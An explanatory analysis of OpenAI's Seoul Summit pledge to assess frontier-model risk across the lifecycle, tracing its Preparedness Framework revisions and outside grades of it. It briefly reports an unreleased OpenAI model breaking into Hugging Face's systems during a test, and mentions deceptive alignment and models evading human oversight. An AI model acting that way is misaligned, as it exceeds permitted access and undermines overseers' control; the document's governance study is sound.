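# OpenAI's Seoul pledge to assess risk across a model's lifecycle, and the Midas Project's grade

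## What did OpenAI promise at Seoul about assessing risk?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and fifteen other technology companies made a voluntary pledge called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In Commitment I, the first of its eight parts, they promise to assess the risks of their most advanced AI models "across the AI lifecycle", which includes the months before a model exists as well as its release and use. People can reasonably disagree about how much a company must do in those early months, because the pledge includes the words "as appropriate".

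### The summit and its signatories

The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea co-hosted the summit six months after the first one, at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the sixteen companies. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) had joined by 7 February 2025, when MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported their names. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to work together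 on thresholds for severe risks, but that agreement is separate from the companies' pledge and places no duty on OpenAI.

The pledge has no legal force and defines no specific risk thresholds, as Sloan (2024) pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* on the day it was made. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in the government's press release, but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Because the pledge is not binding, no court or regulator is responsible for interpreting it, so anyone judging whether OpenAI kept it has to rely on the text and on what the people involved said about it.

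Each company that signed the pledge promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Such a framework is a company's written policy for measuring the dangers of its models and acting on the results. The summit took place in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that graded the signatories in its Seoul Tracker, treated 10 February as the deadline, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

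OpenAI was early in meeting the basic duty to publish a framework. It had released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and it pointed to it again in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), just before the Paris summit. Many other signatories were late. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories as of December 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

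### Frontier models and risk assessment

The signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models. A system is a model, meaning the trained network, together with the software around it, such as filters and tools. An old frontier model no longer meets the definition once better ones appear. Nobody can measure before training whether a planned model will match the best existing ones, so to assess risk that early, a company has to forecast that it will and treat it as a frontier model from the start.

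The pledge doesn't define risk assessment, but the term has a fairly settled meaning elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In those standards, risk assessment covers identification, analysis and evaluation. For example, a company might worry that its model could help an amateur attack a power grid. To identify the risk, the company writes down who might try this and how. To analyze it, the company tests whether the model can carry out the steps, and estimates how likely an attack would be and how much harm it would do. To evaluate it, the company compares that estimate with a limit it fixed beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

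Older industries can often express that limit as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have no comparable figure and mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. This treats capability as a proxy for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues object that it often neglects context, such as which attackers are active. Test scores alone are therefore rarely a complete risk assessment.

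### Commitment I, clause by clause

The wording has stayed the same since OpenAI signed. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists only one update, which added signatories in February 2025. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, has a plain-text copy under the same title.

Commitment I begins with a firm promise that the companies "will" assess the risks of their frontier models or systems across the AI lifecycle, but they did not define the lifecycle. *AI Governance Day*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, starts its list of stages with design and then training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which adapts the stages in international standards, lists design and development, then testing and deployment, then operation and monitoring. If operation counts,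 the promise to assess risk still applies after release. The Singapore document supports continued assessment because developers find it hard to predict a model's behaviour in use from earlier tests alone.

The companies promised to assess risks "before deploying that model or system" and, "as appropriate, before and during training". "As appropriate" qualifies only the assessments before and during training, because it comes after the "and" and introduces the words about training. Where the phrase qualifies something already mentioned, it comes at the end, as in "home governments as appropriate". Every signatory has therefore promised to assess each frontier model before deploying it, and has discretion only over the assessments before and during training.

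The word "deploying" may or may not cover internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, regretted on the day of the pledge that it had nothing on internal deployment. If internal use counts, a company must assess a model before its own staff start relying on it; otherwise, the company may use the model for months before the unqualified duty to assess it applies.

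The rest of Commitment I covers the content of an assessment and switches from "will" to "should". Companies should consider what the model can do and the context in which they develop and deploy it. The same model poses different risks as a filtered chatbot than as an agent with access to a company's servers.

They should also consider how well their mitigations work against "foreseeable use and misuse". Mitigations are measures that reduce risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Risk managers call the risk before mitigations "inherent" and the risk that remains afterwards "residual". A company needs some idea of both to know what its mitigations achieve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks commonly require companies to test a model's capabilities first, then analyse the remaining risk once safeguards are in place. The practice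 of foreseeing misuse is less developed. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

The last item is the results of internal and external evaluations, again "as appropriate". An external evaluation is a test by someone outside the company, such as an independent evaluator or the company's home government (for OpenAI, the US government). It is unclear whether "as appropriate" applies to both kinds of evaluation or only to external ones. Either way, a company could meet Commitment I without outside testing if it could defend the view that such testing was not appropriate for that model. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman judged that no company was yet doing a good job of sharing models with external evaluators before release.

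Commitment I covers only assessing how risky a model is. Commitment II covers the thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, Commitment III covers the mitigations that keep risks below those thresholds, and Commitment IV covers the processes a company follows when a model reaches them.

### A strict and a lenient reading

On a strict reading, a company must produce a documented risk assessment before training, during training, before deployment and after deployment. "As appropriate" then lets the company adapt the form and depth of the early assessments to the case, but not skip them. The documentation requirement comes from other parts of the pledge, where the companies promise to demonstrate how they have met the commitments and, in Commitment VII, to be publicly transparent about carrying them out, except where this would increase risk or disproportionately expose sensitive commercial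 information.

Some descriptions of the pledge were this broad. Lee Jong Ho, Korea's science minister, said he expected safety measures "throughout the entire AI lifecycle of design, development, deployment and use". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, summarised Commitment I in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* as assessing risks throughout the lifecycle, without the qualifier. These are loose paraphrases, though, and Lee was speaking of safety measures in general.

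A better argument for strictness is that tests on a finished model come too late for some dangers. Thieves could steal a model during training, and staff may use an early version before the model is finished. Before training there is no model to test, so the work is to forecast the planned model's capabilities and decide which threats to study and how much security to put in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies can feasibly do risk management work before the final training run, and that doing it then keeps the burden down.

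The lenient reading lets the company decide when an early assessment is appropriate, and the company may decide that none is. This reading fits the words more naturally, because if the drafters had wanted an assessment before every training run, they could have left the qualifier out, as they did for deployment. It also fits what companies wrote in their frameworks. METR found that these typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, and did not list evaluations before training. In its statement on the day of signing, OpenAI (2024) put testing before release first among ten safety practices. It also mentioned safety measures "at every stage of the model's life cycle", but a measure such as making training data safer need not involve assessing the model's risks.

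Under the lenient reading, outsiders can hardly check whether a company has kept its promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most used phrases like "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. They grant that this flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain, but argue that it limits what outsiders can verify. A company that never found an early assessment appropriate would keep this part of the promise by doing nothing. To avoid that, the lenient reading must at least require the company to have considered whether an early assessment was appropriate for each model, and to be able to give its reason.

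A company might train a new frontier model without first assessing its risks, then spend two months testing the finished model for dangerous capabilities, with the safeguards off and then on, bringing in outside evaluators and writing up the results before release. Under both readings, the company has properly assessed the model before deployment. Under the strict reading, it has still broken Commitment I, because it failed to assess the risks during training, and testing after training is over cannot make up for that. Under the lenient reading, it has kept the pledge if it judged that this training run did not call for an assessment, perhaps because the model was a small step up from one it had already tested. But even the lenient reading requires the company to at least consider whether an assessment is needed, so if nobody did, it has broken the pledge. A company that made careful forecasts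 before training and then released the model untested would break the pledge under both readings.

### The clause on changing approach

The signatories also said their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and promised to be open about any changes and publish their reasons. In the government's press release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science".

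The clause covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so a company may revise even Commitment I. It must still achieve the outcome that Commitment I serves, which is to effectively identify, assess and manage risks "when developing and deploying" its models. A company that had always assessed its models before training could therefore stop, publish its reasons and stay within the pledge, as long as it still had an effective way of assessing risk during development. If it stopped without explanation, it would break the promise of openness however one reads "as appropriate".

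According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed from its framework a promise to pause development unilaterally. They also report that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments between February and August 2025, without a clear justification. Both companies loosened their commitments, but only Anthropic did so in the way the Seoul clause allows.

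## How does OpenAI say it assesses risk at each stage?

OpenAI says it assesses the risks of its models from before development until after release, but its published rules commit it to less. They require tests before release but leave most of the earlier work to OpenAI's judgment. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its only numerical rule for testing during training.

### OpenAI's claims that it meets the pledge

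On the day it signed, OpenAI described the pledge as "aligning with steps we have already taken" and named its Preparedness Framework as the kind of document the commitments call for. It added that it would have to change some practices for its next frontier model, including allowing more time for safety testing before major launches.

OpenAI relied on the Framework again in its progress report of 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. It wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling" its earlier pledges, and described scoring each risk with and without safety measures to check that a model was acceptable before release. It did not address the Seoul commitments one by one. It said little about the period before and during training, beyond describing a team that forecasts capabilities and a ban on further developing models that still score above "high" once safety measures are in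 place.

OpenAI makes its broadest claim in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire it answered under a G7 reporting scheme and published on 15 April. In the "pre-development phase", OpenAI wrote, "we begin with an initial risk assessment" to identify hazards and set safety objectives. It then described repeated testing during development, safety evaluations before deployment, and monitoring and further evaluations afterwards. If OpenAI does all this for every frontier model, its timing satisfies even the strict reading of Commitment I. But it did not explain who makes the initial assessment, what goes into it or whether anyone writes it down. On the same day, OpenAI published Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which does not include an initial assessment before development. Version 2 does include a "holistic risk assessment", but OpenAI uses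 it to choose which kinds of capability to watch, not to examine a particular model before training.

### What the Preparedness Framework measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. OpenAI was to rate a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, before and after applying safety measures.

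The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, 2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the Framework. It has moved nuclear risks and some kinds of autonomy to Research Categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds.

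A model reaches the High threshold when its abilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold when they open a new route "with no ready precedent". For example, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

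### From a test result to a decision

Under Version 2, OpenAI starts with automated tests that it calls Scalable Evaluations. Each has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best supporting software available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use the model.

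Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a Deep Dive, which is slower work such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. This is a fairly complete risk assessment as international standards define the term, and a better one than test scores alone.

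The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without consulting them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.

The beta had much the same structure, but it also tasked a dedicated Preparedness team with sending a monthly report to the group, the leadership and the board. Version 2 does not include the monthly report. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team the month before, which OpenAI disputes.

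### The promises at each stage

The table gives the operative words of both versions. A "duty" here is something OpenAI unconditionally says it will do, although no law enforces it.

| Stage | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Evaluations "including before, during, and after training". Duty | Extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach Critical capability". No duty to make a forecast or run a test |
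| During training | Evaluations "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase". Duty | "If justified by our forecasts and threat models", OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint". Duty only if OpenAI finds it justified |
| Before release | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". Duty | "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations". Duty |
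| Internal deployment | No separate promise | Covers "significant agents deployed only internally". Duty, for some systems |
| After release | "ongoing monitoring of misuse". Intention | "reassess our evaluations as needed". Intention |

OpenAI presumably meant testing earlier models and forecasting from them when it referred to evaluations "before" training. The beta gives a hypothetical example of such a forecast, in which the Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique and projects that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. In the example, OpenAI then stops training until it has measures in place to reduce the risk.

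Several rules in Version 2 depend on forecasts like this one. For example, if a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before making a formal finding. But OpenAI does not promise to make a forecast for each planned model, so these rules may never apply to a model without one.

Version 2 has stronger rules for internal deployment than the beta. In the beta, OpenAI defined deployment as release "for external impact", so the limits on deployment did not apply to use by its own staff. Version 2 covers agents that only staff will use if they substantially increase what the most advanced systems can do. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity. Misalignment here means the risk that the model acts against its developers' wishes.

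In the ordinary case, where OpenAI plans to sell a frontier model, Version 2 requires the tests "prior to deployment", but it is unclear whether this means before staff start to use the model or only before customers do. Commitment I has the same ambiguity.

After release, OpenAI must reassess a model if a significant change in how it offers the model makes the old reports out of date. Examples include letting customers retrain the model or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). OpenAI will also review its safeguards if there is "reasonable evidence" that they are failing. There is no timetable for reassessment, so a model that nobody changes could go years without one, although OpenAI says it watches for new techniques that would make existing models more capable.

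In the beta, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In Version 2, it says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The newer wording is closer to Commitment I, which asks companies to consider external evaluations "as appropriate".

### The rule on doubling effective compute

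In the beta, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The beta does not specify whether the doubling is counted within one training run or from one model to the next. OpenAI's summary from the time, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, specifies tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Stein-Perlman (2023), in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, also understood the rule to require at least one round of tests per doubling.

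Suppose OpenAI trains a new model with four times the raw computing power of the last model it tested, and its algorithms get twice as much out of each unit. Effective compute has grown eightfold (4 × 2). That is three doublings, so the rule requires three rounds of tests, at two, four and eight times the old model's effective compute. In general, an *n*-fold increase requires log₂ *n* rounds, rounded down.

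In this example, the first two rounds take place during training and the third at the end. The new model gains half of its effective compute between the second and third rounds, so a dangerous ability could emerge then and go unnoticed for weeks. The rule was therefore a fairly loose minimum, but it depended on a quantity OpenAI could measure and left less room to argue that a particular training run didn't need tests.

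Version 2 drops the rule and does not replace it with another measure of training compute. Planned deployments now trigger testing. The Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of ..." and whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

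For the eightfold training run, Version 2 therefore requires tests before release, but not during training unless OpenAI's forecasts and threat models justify them. The introduction says OpenAI measures capabilities "before we deploy our models and during development", which suggests that it expected to keep testing during training. But that sentence describes OpenAI's practice and doesn't set a minimum amount of testing.

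How much this matters depends on how one reads "as appropriate" in Commitment I. A framework that permits a whole training run without an assessment falls short on a strict reading, though the condition in Version 2 looks acceptable on a lenient one. But OpenAI can properly judge whether a run needs an early assessment only if someone makes a forecast for that run, and Version 2 doesn't require a forecast.

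The pledge also requires openness about such changes, which OpenAI did not provide. Version 2's change log omits the end of the doubling rule, although it has twelve items, including one on the lower priority OpenAI now gives to safety drills.

### Safeguards during development

Under Version 2, a High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. During development, a High model needs only security controls, such as strict limits on who can access its weights. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

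In April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. In all three Tracked Categories, its instruction was to "halt further development" until it had specified them. Similarly, under the beta, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if the risk after safety measures was "high" or below.

OpenAI can follow this rule only if it learns during training that a model has reached the Critical threshold or is about to. Tests before release would come too late. So the strictest rule in Version 2 depends on testing during training, which Version 2 otherwise leaves to OpenAI's discretion.

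### OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite, and Stein-Perlman's review

OpenAI gave several reasons for the new version. It said stronger models would soon need real safeguards, which take more planning than measuring capabilities does, and it had learned from a year of using the beta. The reason most relevant to Commitment I is that OpenAI needed automated tests that could keep up with improvements to its models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company make these improvements more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

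This may also be why OpenAI dropped the doubling rule, although it didn't say so. If a model can become much more capable with little extra training, counting doublings of compute will miss some important changes. That is a good reason to add other triggers for testing, but a weaker reason to remove the doubling rule, since large training runs can still produce large jumps in ability and the beta already required tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

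Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was better organised than the old one and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. He welcomed its wide scope and its attention to misalignment in internal deployment, which the beta had covered in a single sentence. He mainly objected that OpenAI doesn't explain how sure it must be that its safeguards work. He argued that the Framework "isn't much of a commitment" because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk could fit any level of danger.

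Several of Stein-Perlman's criticisms concern the assessment itself. He thought the beta handled forecasting better, since Version 2 hardly mentions it. He noted that OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on a model's abilities, when the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. A company can estimate an upper bound by adding a safety margin to its scores to allow for better techniques that may be discovered later, but OpenAI did not mention any margin. He also doubted that OpenAI should do all its testing just before release. It had rushed tests before to avoid delaying a launch, and he thought earlier tests with a margin would be better than hurried tests on the final model.

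He added that OpenAI had ignored some of its promises in the beta, including the one about independent audits, and called the new wording on outside evaluators "weaker but more honest". He expected OpenAI's leaders to do as they wished, whatever the Safety Advisory Group or the board thought. We can't tell from the text whether he is right, but it does give leadership the power to act without the group's advice.

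### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It includes much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. For most of these risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. In cybersecurity and biology, the second and third tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

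The document states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development and after deployment. In Commitment I, the companies wrote that they "will" assess risks across the lifecycle. OpenAI's sentence is too weak as a statement of how it keeps that pledge, because even on the lenient reading a company has to consider an early assessment for each model, whereas "may" would allow OpenAI not to consider one at all.

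It would be unfair to read the word as a retreat, though, because OpenAI wrote the document for regulators, and a company has good reason to promise them no more than the law requires. The word may also just mean that assessments can happen at several points. The duties in the Preparedness Framework still apply. But neither document contains a firm promise to assess every frontier model before or during training.

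The wording is firmer elsewhere. Models the document covers undergo automated tests before deployment, as they do under the Preparedness Framework. For its most capable models, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its report on the model's risks. Version 2 contains nothing as definite about the period after release. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. Lighter tests between full assessments are optional.

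The document has two notable gaps. First, it covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Second, OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation better than testing before release. That view is reasonable, since the risk depends on how people use a model, but it doesn't fit well with a pledge to assess risks before deployment.

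### Since Version 2

OpenAI has announced a third version of its Preparedness Framework but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time, in cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*, which still cited the April 2025 Framework.

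Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI explained that most of the Framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building.

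OpenAI has described stricter practices in separate posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from trial and feedback. This comes closer to the strict reading of Commitment I than anything in Version 2. But it is OpenAI's view of what the rules should be, and the company added that it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

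OpenAI's latest account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it.

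If OpenAI writes that review into the next version of the Framework, it will remove the doubt about whether tests must come before internal deployment. But the first of the three stages includes training, so a review at the end of that stage cannot serve as an assessment before training begins.

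## How did the Midas Project grade OpenAI, and why?

In February 2025 the Midas Project gave OpenAI a B- at best. The only fault it announced in OpenAI's policy was that the risk thresholds were vague and incomplete. It found the same fault across all the companies, so readers can learn little about Commitment I from the grade. Two later studies examined OpenAI's framework more closely. One found no schedule for testing models, and the other concluded that the framework doesn't guarantee any safety practice.

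### The tracker and its results

The Midas Project is a tax-exempt American nonprofit that began in early 2024 and relies largely on volunteers. It monitors whether AI companies follow their own policies and campaigns publicly when they don't.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, announced the Seoul Tracker on the first day of the Paris summit, when the companies' frameworks were due. On the forum LessWrong, he asked readers not to take the grades too seriously. He called them "one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written" and, where he had evidence, as implemented. He planned to update the tracker as companies published or changed their policies.

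The Midas Project says the tracker covers "five key components". These are probably Commitments I to V, which the pledge groups under the aim of identifying, assessing and managing risk. (In Commitment V, according to AGORA's copy of the text, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four.) If so, a company's letter grade depends only partly on Commitment I.

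The Midas Project summarised the results on 19 February in a press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy carried. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge.

That leaves six companies that had fulfilled them all. The release doesn't name the six, but OpenAI was probably among them. The Midas Project praised the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

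So a company could fulfil every component and still get no more than a B-. This is probably because a company fulfils a component by publishing a policy that addresses it, while the letter grade also reflects how good the policy is. For example, a company might say it will add safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help to a criminal. That sets a threshold, as the pledge requires, but outsiders can't tell when a model has reached it.

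Johnston's remarks on other companies show that he found this line hard to draw. Meta had promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable", and Google had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfilled a commitment. He wrote that many people expected such policies to make companies compete on safety. Another theory he described was that companies would try out practices that regulators could later copy. But he thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

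### How much the grade shows about OpenAI

The press release doesn't give OpenAI's exact letter grade or any finding about its performance on Commitment I, and it refers readers to the tracker's website for each company's rating. Its criticism of thresholds mainly concerns Commitment II. Vague thresholds also weaken risk assessment, because they leave no clear limit to compare the risk with. But the criticism doesn't address whether OpenAI assesses risk early enough, which is the disputed part of Commitment I.

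The grade in the press release is also out of date. When the tracker launched, the beta of the Preparedness Framework was still in force, including its rule on testing at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI dropped that rule in Version 2 two months later. Johnston planned to regrade OpenAI and may have done so since. A new grade could be higher or lower, since Version 2 is weaker than the beta on testing during training and stronger on internal deployment.

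Johnston judged mainly what companies had written, but he had some evidence about OpenAI's conduct. In January 2025 he had complained that OpenAI ran dangerous-capability tests for its o1 model on a near-final checkpoint rather than the released version. He wrote that OpenAI was "already struggling to adhere to its preparedness framework". The press release doesn't mention the episode, so it is unclear whether it affected the grade.

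He was also campaigning about OpenAI's plan to convert from a nonprofit. Shortly before launching the tracker, he set up a tool to help people write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to scrutinise the plan. The grade may still be fair, but it is worth comparing with the work of researchers who published their scoring rules.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues did their study of twelve companies' frameworks at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on them from 0% (no mention of the practice) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. One researcher first scored each part, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. For OpenAI, they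 scored Version 2 of its framework.

OpenAI scored 33% overall, just behind Anthropic at 34% and well above the median of 18%. The one-point gap between the leaders is not meaningful, because Stelling and colleagues put OpenAI's score for risk governance at 35% in one table and 39% in another, and the higher figure would bring the two companies level. The standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so 33% is not comparable to a failing exam mark. A framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve companies would score only 51%.

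The criteria most relevant to Commitment I concern how a company tests its models' capabilities:

| Criterion | Weight | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| How often the company tests | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Allowance for improvements made after training | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Outside experts vet the test methods | 15% | 10% | 10% |
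| Outside experts repeat the tests | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 36% | 64% |

OpenAI scored highest of the twelve companies for its test methods, but it got the lowest possible score for how often it promises to run them. Anthropic got full marks on frequency because it tied its tests to both fixed time intervals and growth in computing power. Naver, which promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, got 90%.

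Version 2 requires tests before each covered deployment, but this rule sets no minimum for testing during a long training run that ends in a single release. A score of zero may still seem harsh, because a company that releases models often would test often. The beta would presumably have scored better, since its doubling rule resembles the rules that earned Anthropic and Naver high marks.

This weakness barely affects the overall score. Test frequency is a quarter of the group of criteria in the table. That group is 40% of the monitoring score, which is half of the risk treatment score, which is a quarter of the total. Frequency therefore makes up 1.25% of the overall score (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25), and full marks for it would have raised OpenAI's total only from 33% to about 34%. A framework can thus rank near the top without any definite promise about the stage at issue between the two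 readings of Commitment I.

Stelling and colleagues found another gap at the start of the process, when a company identifies risks. No company scored above 10% for processes to discover kinds of risk it didn't already know about. OpenAI had promised a "dedicated workstream" for this in the beta but dropped the promise in Version 2.

They partly agreed with the Midas Project on thresholds. OpenAI scored only 16% for defining how much risk it will accept, because it states how large a harm counts as severe but not what probability of such a harm it would tolerate. But its capability thresholds were among the clearest of the twelve. One of them includes a number. A model reaches a threshold for self-improvement if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

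Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited because they scored only the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also checked only whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is good. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which draws on more than frameworks, gives OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

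### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, reached a harsher verdict on Version 2. They used affordance theory, which studies how a thing's design makes some actions easier and others harder. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. In the version they used, a thing can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. People can work around all of these except demands and refusals.

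They applied these terms to the rules for OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the risks in the Framework with 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature. In their view, the Framework requests some evaluation in three categories, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. It doesn't demand evaluation in any category, because the chief executive has power over the advisory group and the resources for testing, and nothing forces the board to step in.

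The count of categories is a weak criticism of how OpenAI has kept the Seoul pledge. The companies promised frameworks "focused on severe risks", whereas the 24 categories include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and declining job quality. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI also tests for some of these risks outside the Framework. Their claim that the Framework "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities is also weak, and "allows" would be more accurate. The claim rests on OpenAI's removal of the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work.

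Their central claim, that the Framework demands nothing, is true in the sense they intend. But hardly any voluntary policy could pass this test, since a company can always ignore its own document. The beta's doubling rule would have counted as a mere request, just like the looser "if justified" in Version 2. The method therefore can't distinguish strong promises from weak ones, which anyone judging OpenAI on Commitment I needs to do.

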